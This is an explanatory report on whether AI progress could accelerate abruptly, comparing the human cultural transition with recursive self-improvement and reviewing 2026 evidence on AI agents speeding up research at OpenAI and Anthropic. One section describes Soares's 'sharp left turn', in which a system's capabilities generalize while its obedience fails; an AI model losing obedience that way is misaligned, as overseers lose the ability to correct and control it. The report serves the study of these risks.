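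He gave a 40% chance that advanced cultural skills are not very useful until an animal has nearly human levels of general and social ability. Work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland suggests this is because a small improvement in copying can make knowledge last much longer, so the value of culture may rise abruptly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first faulty copy comes at the tenth attempt on average. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth.

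The remaining 15% went to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general abilities. In either of these last two cases, an abrupt gain could occur even if selection had favored culture all along, and AI developers might then see an abrupt gain too.

However, the copying figures apply to a single skill. Cracking a nut is easier to copy than making a boat, so different skills would start to be copied reliably at different times. Unless many of them depended on one another, culture as a whole could grow more smoothly than any one skill.

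On the second claim, Ngo pointed out that researchers can overlook important ideas for years. Many dismissed neural networks, now the basis of most AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Ngo also doubted that anyone studying chimpanzees would have predicted huge benefits from culture without having seen an example.

The effect of discovering an idea late depends on how the idea interacts with computing power. If new ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power will smooth out the effect of missed ideas. If the idea makes extra computing power more valuable, discovering it late, when computing power is plentiful, could cause a larger jump. Ngo leaned toward the second possibility for modern AI.

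But Christiano's argument depends on developers judging each system by how useful it is, not on their finding every good idea early. Natural selection did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Ngo's better objection is that developers may be unable to train for everything they want. They may train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow, as with GPT-3, which was trained to predict text. An ability that nobody can train for directly could then appear suddenly.

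Even so, its economic effect might be gradual, because people can do the parts of a job that an AI system cannot, whereas a wild animal has to manage every part of its life. Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but far from convincing, and moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast transition.

### The sharp left turn and the waste of learning

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that one team's AI system will at some point begin to perform well far outside its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He expects its obedience to fail at the same time, and calls this a "sharp left turn". His main precedent is humans, who can now fly much faster and higher than other animals, and with much heavier loads, although natural selection did not train them in rocket engineering.

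The prediction does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Soares notes that humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He also mentions the objection that culture gave humans their advantage, but does not answer it.

His examples strengthen that objection. People first flew in free balloons in 1783, when the species was already about 300,000 years old. A graph of human flying altitude would be flat for nearly all of the species' history, then rise suddenly because of accumulated technology.

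The AI researcher Quintin Pope developed the objection in 2023, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning dies with them. Only genetic change carries over to the next generation, and it is extremely slow. Culture let humans pass on some of what each generation learned, and progress sped up because so much learning had previously been lost.

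Pope illustrates the scale of the waste with a rough calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in one generation of natural selection. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The number means little, because one adjustment in one brain is not equivalent to a generation of selection across a whole population, and most people learn much the same things as their neighbors. But animals certainly learned vastly more than they passed on.

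Pope argues that AI training has no comparable reserve of discarded learning to draw on. Developers already use most of their computing power to train large models, which learn human culture directly from text. Developers do not delete the results of billions of learning steps each time they make a small change to the design.

Developers often train a new model from scratch, but reusing the work that went into earlier models would help far less than culture helped humans. If each new model takes four times as much computing to train as the last, all earlier models together took only a third as much as the newest one. In experiments with one learning process nested inside another, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one, compared with about a billion times as much in Pope's figures for humans.

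Ngo had already raised a similar point in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. He said that the rapid human advance came partly from a cultural shift that AI training would lack. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have other advantages. People cannot join brains together or make them much larger, but developers can run more and more of an AI system.

Pope does not rule out very fast progress. AI systems could speed up AI research or quickly gather new data in a field such as biology. He argues that people should judge these possibilities from evidence about AI, because neither involves the mechanism that made the human transition so sudden.

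### Byrnes on what else culture needs

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, replies that Pope explains only part of cultural progress. People generate ideas and pass them on, but they also select the better ones and keep building on them. Language models already pass on ideas very efficiently, but Byrnes argues that adding reliable selection and open-ended accumulation would make a much larger difference.

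For example, Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Programs can do something similar in chess because the rules determine who has won, and in formal mathematics because software can check each step of a proof. But people developed mathematics long before such software existed, by judging for themselves which ideas made sense. Byrnes thinks AI would need similar judgment to advance in fields such as philosophy or military strategy, where no automatic check exists.

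Like Pope, he considers evolution a poor model of AI training. He prefers the story of Ev, an imaginary designer who builds humans with modern brains, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and returns in 2025. Their technology would astonish her, although nobody had changed her design. Ev represents a team of AI developers, and her absence represents a period when AI systems learn and invent with little supervision.

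Ev would probably be even more astonished if she came back after another 100,000 years. Byrnes therefore rejects the idea that culture gave humans a single burst of progress that ended once they began accumulating knowledge. This point is persuasive, but it does not show that an AI system would outpace human society. AI joins a society that is already accumulating knowledge, so its effect depends on how much faster it can accumulate it.

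Byrnes wrote in 2025 that no released model could select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. A scientific community removes mistakes from its textbooks, but a model could revise its ideas only within a limited working memory or when its developers retrained it. He expected the missing abilities to arrive over perhaps a couple of years rather than in a single training run.

Some of the supporting examples soon became outdated. Byrnes said that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but warned that this could change at any time. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, among AI's later achievements. Such results show that AI can now go well beyond known mathematics, though mathematics is also the field where results are easiest to check.

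### Lasting memory and training on model output

An AI system that forgets each conversation when it ends is in much the same position as Yudkowsky's cat. Developers can change this by letting agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, save notes and programs for later use. They can also train the next model on the current model's best work. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it keeps the changes it helps to make and uses the changed version in later rounds.

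Lasting memory could reproduce the human transition only if AI systems currently waste a similar amount of learning. Suppose a company uses ten times as much computing to run a model as it used to train it, and the model keeps nothing from that work. If the model kept everything, about 11 times as much computing would contribute to its training. That would be a major gain, but far smaller than Pope's factor of 100,000. Computing is an imperfect measure, though, because an hour of computing on a new scientific problem may teach a model more than an hour on old web pages.

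AI systems also have an advantage in copying. In the calculations about chains of learners, even a 1% error rate spoils a skill after about 100 copies. Computers can copy files almost without error, and one agent can share a useful program with a million others in much less time than a person takes to teach an apprentice. But AI systems still need a good way to decide which of their notes to keep.

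Training on model output runs into the same problem. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that a model's performance levels off and can even get worse when developers repeatedly train it on its own unfiltered output. The results can be much better if the model first uses extra computing to search for good answers. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, worked this way. Its search found better moves than its first guesses, and it then learned to guess those moves.

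AlphaZero could use the rules of each game to determine who had won. Most fields have no comparable rules for judging success, and Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall or go wrong if methods for evaluating AI systems do not keep up with the systems. This supports Byrnes's view that selection matters as much as memory.

In the same report, the researchers say it is very unlikely that a modern model trained on an equally large amount of text, but containing only the science known before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. No person of that time could have done so either, and humans got there only after more than two centuries of new experiments and mathematics. The example shows how much today's models depend on human culture, but not whether many models with lasting memory and access to experiments could eventually develop a culture of their own.

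### Three forms of self-improvement

*From AGI to ASI*, the June 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues, divides recursive self-improvement into three forms based on human history: genetic, memetic (cultural) and cooperative.

| Form | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Changes in DNA | Better code, model designs, training methods and chips |
| Cultural | Books, tools, teaching and science | Saved notes, software, proofs and training data made by earlier models |
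| Cooperative | Division of labor | Groups of agents that specialize and share work |

Genetic changes affect how well a system could perform with the best possible data and enough computing, while cultural changes affect what it can do with the knowledge available. AlphaZero shows the difference, since it went from random to superhuman play with no change to its design.

Cooperation frees resources that a group can reinvest. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting, even if he had owned many books. They are unsure how much this benefit of cooperation will matter for AI. Groups of AI agents currently gain mostly from working in parallel, since many of the agents are copies of one general model with different instructions.

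Since *Homo sapiens* appeared, human culture and cooperation have advanced much faster than human genes. AI systems can edit their own code and designs quickly and precisely, so Genewein and colleagues suggest that the equivalent of genetic improvement could play a much larger part in AI than it has in recent human history. This limits Pope's argument. Even if AI has already absorbed most of the benefit of human culture, it could still gain from redesigning itself, which people have never been able to do with their own brains.

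Even when a design is quick to edit, testing whether the new version works can slow progress. A change to a few lines of code may take minutes to write and weeks of training to test, though this is still far faster than natural selection.

### How much of the gap was a return on selection?

Yudkowsky attributes most of human success to selection, because selection built the brains that made culture possible. Hanson attributes much less to it, because he thinks modest changes to the brain allowed whole societies to accumulate the rest of our capabilities through culture. Henrich describes a feedback loop that makes the effects of genes and culture hard to separate. Selection improved people's ability to learn, but culture supplied much of the pressure behind that selection, so culture caused some of the brain's growth.

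If, as Christiano argues, selection barely favored skill at technology or science before the human lineage began to depend on them, then a calculation of returns should leave out most of the earlier selection on brains. The human jump could reflect a small amount of selection in a new direction, and it would be little evidence of what happens when developers push in the same direction for decades.

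Pope would attribute most of the jump in capability to humans no longer losing what individuals learned. That gain could happen only once, and AI received much of it by training on human text. Byrnes would attribute the jump to humans acquiring the last of the abilities that open-ended progress requires. If AI still lacks some of those abilities, a fairly small improvement could bring another large gain.

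Genes and culture also multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. The table gives invented scores for what a group could achieve.

| | Little inherited knowledge | Modern inherited knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ape brains | 1 | 2 |
| Human brains | 5 | 1,000 |

Better brains multiply the score by 5 if there is little knowledge to inherit, and by 500 if there is a lot. Modern knowledge doubles the score of the apes, who can hardly use it, but multiplies the humans' score by 200. Someone could therefore use the same four numbers to credit selection, by citing the 500, or culture, by citing the 200.

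The factor of 500 in the right-hand column does not show how much would be gained by improving AI, even though AI already has access to modern knowledge. The factor includes the benefit of becoming able to use that knowledge at all, and current language models have gained much of that benefit because they can already read textbooks and write programs. The next improvement would have to come from using the same knowledge better than people do, or from adding to it faster, and the comparison between humans and chimpanzees does not measure either.

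## What changes when the thing being improved does the improving?

Natural selection did not get better at improving brains as hominins became cleverer, but AI research depends on the intelligence of whoever does it. If a new AI system writes better training code or plans better experiments than the last one, its developers can use it to build its successor.

Human civilization is a partial precedent, because people have used what they learned to make further advances for thousands of years. But as Yudkowsky points out in his 2013 report, nobody could redesign the brain while civilization grew. Economic history therefore shows what happens when nearly everything improves except the minds doing the work, and even then growth sped up greatly.

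### The reinvestment equation

Let I stand for a mind's intelligence, starting at 1, and let b say how quickly improvement gets harder as I rises. If the effort put into improvement is constant, then:

dI/dt = I^(−b)

The left-hand side is the speed of improvement. When b is 0, equal gains take equal effort, so intelligence rises at a constant speed. When b is 1, the speed halves each time intelligence doubles. This is a rough model of natural selection of steady strength.

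Now suppose that the mind does the research itself, and that its effort grows as I^a. If a is 1, a mind that is twice as intelligent gets through twice as much research in the same time. The equation becomes:

dI/dt = I^a × I^(−b) = I^(a − b)

Yudkowsky's step of "folding in" amounts to raising a from zero while leaving b unchanged. The outcome depends on whether a − b is below, equal to or above 1. In the table, the first doubling of intelligence takes one year.

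| a − b | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | Unlimited |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 2 years |

If a − b is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, intelligence would become infinite by a definite date. No real machine could do that, so the equation would have to stop being accurate before then.

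Yudkowsky thinks the hominin record is consistent with linear returns, which means that b is 0. If a is also 1, the equation is dI/dt = I, whose solution is I = e^t. After ten units of time, intelligence has risen from 1 to about 22,000. With constant effort and the same difficulty, it would have risen to 11. This growth is exponential, so intelligence never becomes infinite in a finite time. It would do so only if a mind twice as intelligent did more than twice as much research, or if improvements got easier to find.

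A self-improving machine can speed up despite diminishing returns if its effort grows faster than the difficulty of further gains. Suppose effort grows as I^a and difficulty as I^b, where I is the machine's intelligence. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the machine gains more points each year than the year before, even though constant effort would bring slower and slower gains. But the hominin record does not rule out that each equal gain took twice as much selection as the last. If difficulty doubles in the same way for the machine, its speed of improvement is I^a divided by 2^I, which eventually falls however large a is.

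### The choice of scale

A machine could keep up with that doubling if each gain in intelligence also doubled its ability to do research. The two effects would cancel, and its intelligence would rise by the same number of points every year. Measured by its research ability, the same machine would improve exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, because a and b have meaning only relative to a chosen scale.

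The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives chess as an example. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in those odds. Ord sees no obvious reason to prefer either measure. The claim that returns on hominin brains were linear also depends on the choice of scale, and there is no agreed scale for the intelligence of *Homo erectus*.

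Divergence, or growth to infinity by some date, depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. The exceptions are scales with a maximum. If a system's average time between mistakes went to infinity next June, its accuracy would only reach 100%. Ord thinks the same could happen with a popular measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The measure rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but the system might still be worse than people at learning new skills.

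Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, but powers of I don't capture this case. If the speed of improvement is I × log(I), each doubling takes less time than the last, yet infinitely many doublings still take infinite time.

### Estimates from research economics

Economists have studied a similar feedback for decades, with technology in place of intelligence. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology A improves at a rate that depends on the number of researchers L:

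dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so with a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

Several researchers have adapted the model to AI by letting A measure the efficiency of software, that is, how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. If an AI system can do research as well as a person, the number of AI researchers is the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

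dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth now diverges if λ is greater than β, even with no new chips. Ord explains that Tom Davidson and colleagues used this approach in a 2026 working paper. The approach avoids measuring intelligence, but it models a growing number of equally able researchers rather than researchers who become more able. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on increasing their own intelligence.

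A small error in the exponents can turn a forecast of accelerating progress into one of slowing progress. Suppose λ is 0.5. After software efficiency has doubled ten times, the next doubling will take half as long as the first if β is 0.4, but twice as long if β is 0.6. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart using data from only a few years of research.

Davidson, Daniel Eth and their co-authors usually quote the ratio λ/β. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, and growth speeds up if it is above 1. Past growth rates give a rough estimate. If research effort grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, the ratio is about 1.2. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would put the ratio at nearly 2 with the same growth in effort.

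In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden made a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, total research effort must grow by a factor of about 1.8 for each doubling of efficiency. The number of AI researchers doubles in the meantime, which is more than enough, so progress speeds up. At 0.4, effort must grow by a factor of 5.7, and progress slows down. They thought it about 60% likely that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year.

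These figures come from human researchers working on a few kinds of software. A 2024 review by Ege Erdil and colleagues also found that returns could be high enough for growth to diverge, but the evidence was mixed. This evidence is still more relevant to machines than the hominin record, because it concerns how hard it is to improve software rather than brains.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

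AI systems that do research need computing power both to think and to run experiments. A company that replaced 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones might not have enough chips for most of them to run experiments. How much this would slow progress depends on how well extra thought can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists measure how well labor can replace computing power with the elasticity of substitution. Labor is quite a good replacement if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, whichever of the two is scarcer limits the result. Suppose the two start out equally important, and research labor then rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort does not quite double, and no amount of additional labor can make it more than double. At an elasticity of 2.58, it rises about 330-fold.

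Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that if the elasticity is below 1, growth in a software-only explosion can diverge only if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. But then human researchers would have been enough to set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

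However, AI models also grew over the same period, so an experiment at close to full scale needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

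The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for the computing power that companies used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

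The speed of AI research depends a lot on how well researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether growth diverges. But if each new AI system needed smaller experiments than the last, research could keep speeding up on the same chips.

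### Generation time

The equations so far model improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain in intelligence immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, developers have to finish a better system before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of each such cycle the generation time, and shows that growth cannot diverge unless this time shrinks toward zero.

If each round of improvement adds the square of the machine's current intelligence, the result depends on whether the gains are continuous or come in steps. With continuous gains, dI/dt = I², and a machine that starts at 1 reaches infinite intelligence in the time one round takes. With stepwise gains, its intelligence after one round is only 2. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 10 trillion in the sixth round. This is far faster than exponential growth, but intelligence is finite after every round. If rounds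 have a fixed length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so intelligence is still finite on that date.

Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in a finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to two years, so gaining a single point in each round is enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total has no limit, so growth stays finite at any given time no matter how quickly the gains increase.

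The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they are improving and take two years to double the chips' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, their speed would become infinite after four years.

A new generation of chips takes time to manufacture, however fast its designers think. Ord expects every loop of self-improvement to take some minimum time. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and designing a better method for the main stage of training takes months. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the software that manages its work, but that software is a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

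If the first round takes two months and each later round is 10% shorter, infinitely many rounds would fit into 20 months. If no round can take less than a week, the rounds stop getting shorter after about 18 months. From then on, growth is exponential if each round multiplies ability by the same factor. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a faster exponential, and level off when improvements run out. Such progress could still be dangerous, since research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

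In hominins, each cycle of improvement took a generation, or about 25 years. Greater intelligence did not shorten the cycle, and the long childhoods that came with bigger brains may have lengthened it. The cycle already seems much shorter in AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. At one model every two months, 150 models would fit into a 25-year human generation.

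The generation time can be longer than the gap between models. If three teams each take six months to build a model and start two months apart, a new model appears every two months, but what people learn from one model may take six months to reach a new one. Ord suggests that policymakers could require AI companies to report their generation times.

### What AI agents contribute at OpenAI

As with hominin brains, to judge the returns on AI research we need to know both how fast progress has been and how much effort went into it. That effort has been rising. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of that money pays for more computing power.

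Some of the new measurements cover only the work that AI does. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

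These were real assignments, which makes the figures more relevant than most test scores. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may have chosen differently as the agents improved. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI itself gave this warning. It also reports that staff credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind the company's two latest models, although one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones.

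The success rates are evidence about a in the reinvestment equation, because they show AI taking on more of the research. They contain no information about b, and they do not show how much faster research as a whole is going. If agents did three-quarters of the work instantly and people still had to do the rest, research would go at most four times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

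The amount of work agents do is an even poorer guide. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* points out that more activity does not by itself show that science is moving faster. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that the agents are valuable, but the researchers were guessing about a hypothetical trade.

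People's estimates of their own speed also need correcting. In a survey on AI use (METR, 2026), participants estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

We would expect a gap of this kind if AI speeds up only part of a job. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. In the simplest version of such a model, each part has a fixed weight. If code's weight is 30%, ten times as much code roughly doubles the value of the research (10^0.3 ≈ 2). The gain is smaller if the parts can't easily replace each other.

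### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results at length.

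METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) puts that share at about 80%, with wide uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

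The index may exaggerate the improvement in general ability because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic said that most of the evidence METR found most informative could help other developers and removed it from the public version of the assessment, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

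The main result is about speed, so estimating returns from it would require knowing how much research effort had grown. In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, staff who used the newest internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. If research labor had risen twelvefold and progress had only doubled in speed, each doubling of labor would have raised the speed by just 21%, a steeply diminishing return. But writing code 12 times as fast does not let a person do 12 times as much research.

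METR looked for signs that returns were falling and found no strong evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would hold back progress over the next 12 months. This part of the assessment bears most directly on returns, but Anthropic removed the detailed analysis, along with other material. METR also changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and was not confident in its final view.

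A doubling of speed isn't a sign that growth will diverge. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would never reach infinity. No measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will diverge, because the equation for growth could change outside the measured range.

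### The wider trend in AI capabilities

Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI compared four measures of AI capability over time. Progress on three of them sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best fit was two straight lines, with a one-time jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

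Developers had begun to use more computing power for each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, and either change could explain the steeper trend. The result therefore shows an acceleration without identifying its cause. Several smooth curves also fitted the data well, so the shape of the acceleration is uncertain.

OpenAI's version of Epoch's index suggests a smaller change than METR found at Anthropic. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's index has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimated for the period since late 2024. The figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, and much of OpenAI's period came before its researchers began to use agents so heavily.

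### Research taste and the price of an improvement

Other tests hold some of the inputs fixed, which makes them more informative about returns. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chose the experiments, and the same coding agent always ran them, so skill at programming could not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a chip common in AI data centers, or last up to 120 hours.

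They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt. A model that reaches an expert's score with half as much computing for experiments gets a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. For frontier models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

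This result matters to the dispute over computing bottlenecks because a researcher who needs less than half as many experiments can partly make up for a shortage of chips. But it does not show that thought can keep replacing experiments without limit, and the tasks were small compared with training a frontier model.

The acceleration also depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn used the models' final scores instead of the computing the models saved, the trend did not change in December 2025, and performance doubled about every 15 months throughout. The two measures can diverge because scores tend to rise more slowly as an attempt goes on. If each additional point takes an expert twice as much computing, a model that finishes three points ahead has a multiplier of 8.

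TasteVal gave every model the problem to work on, so it did not test whether a model could choose a good one. Anthropic's TASTE test comes closer. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

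In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. At that price, halving the training time would take about 69 improvements and cost around $170,000. This estimate gives only one point on the difficulty curve, which depends on how the price changes as the easy improvements run out.
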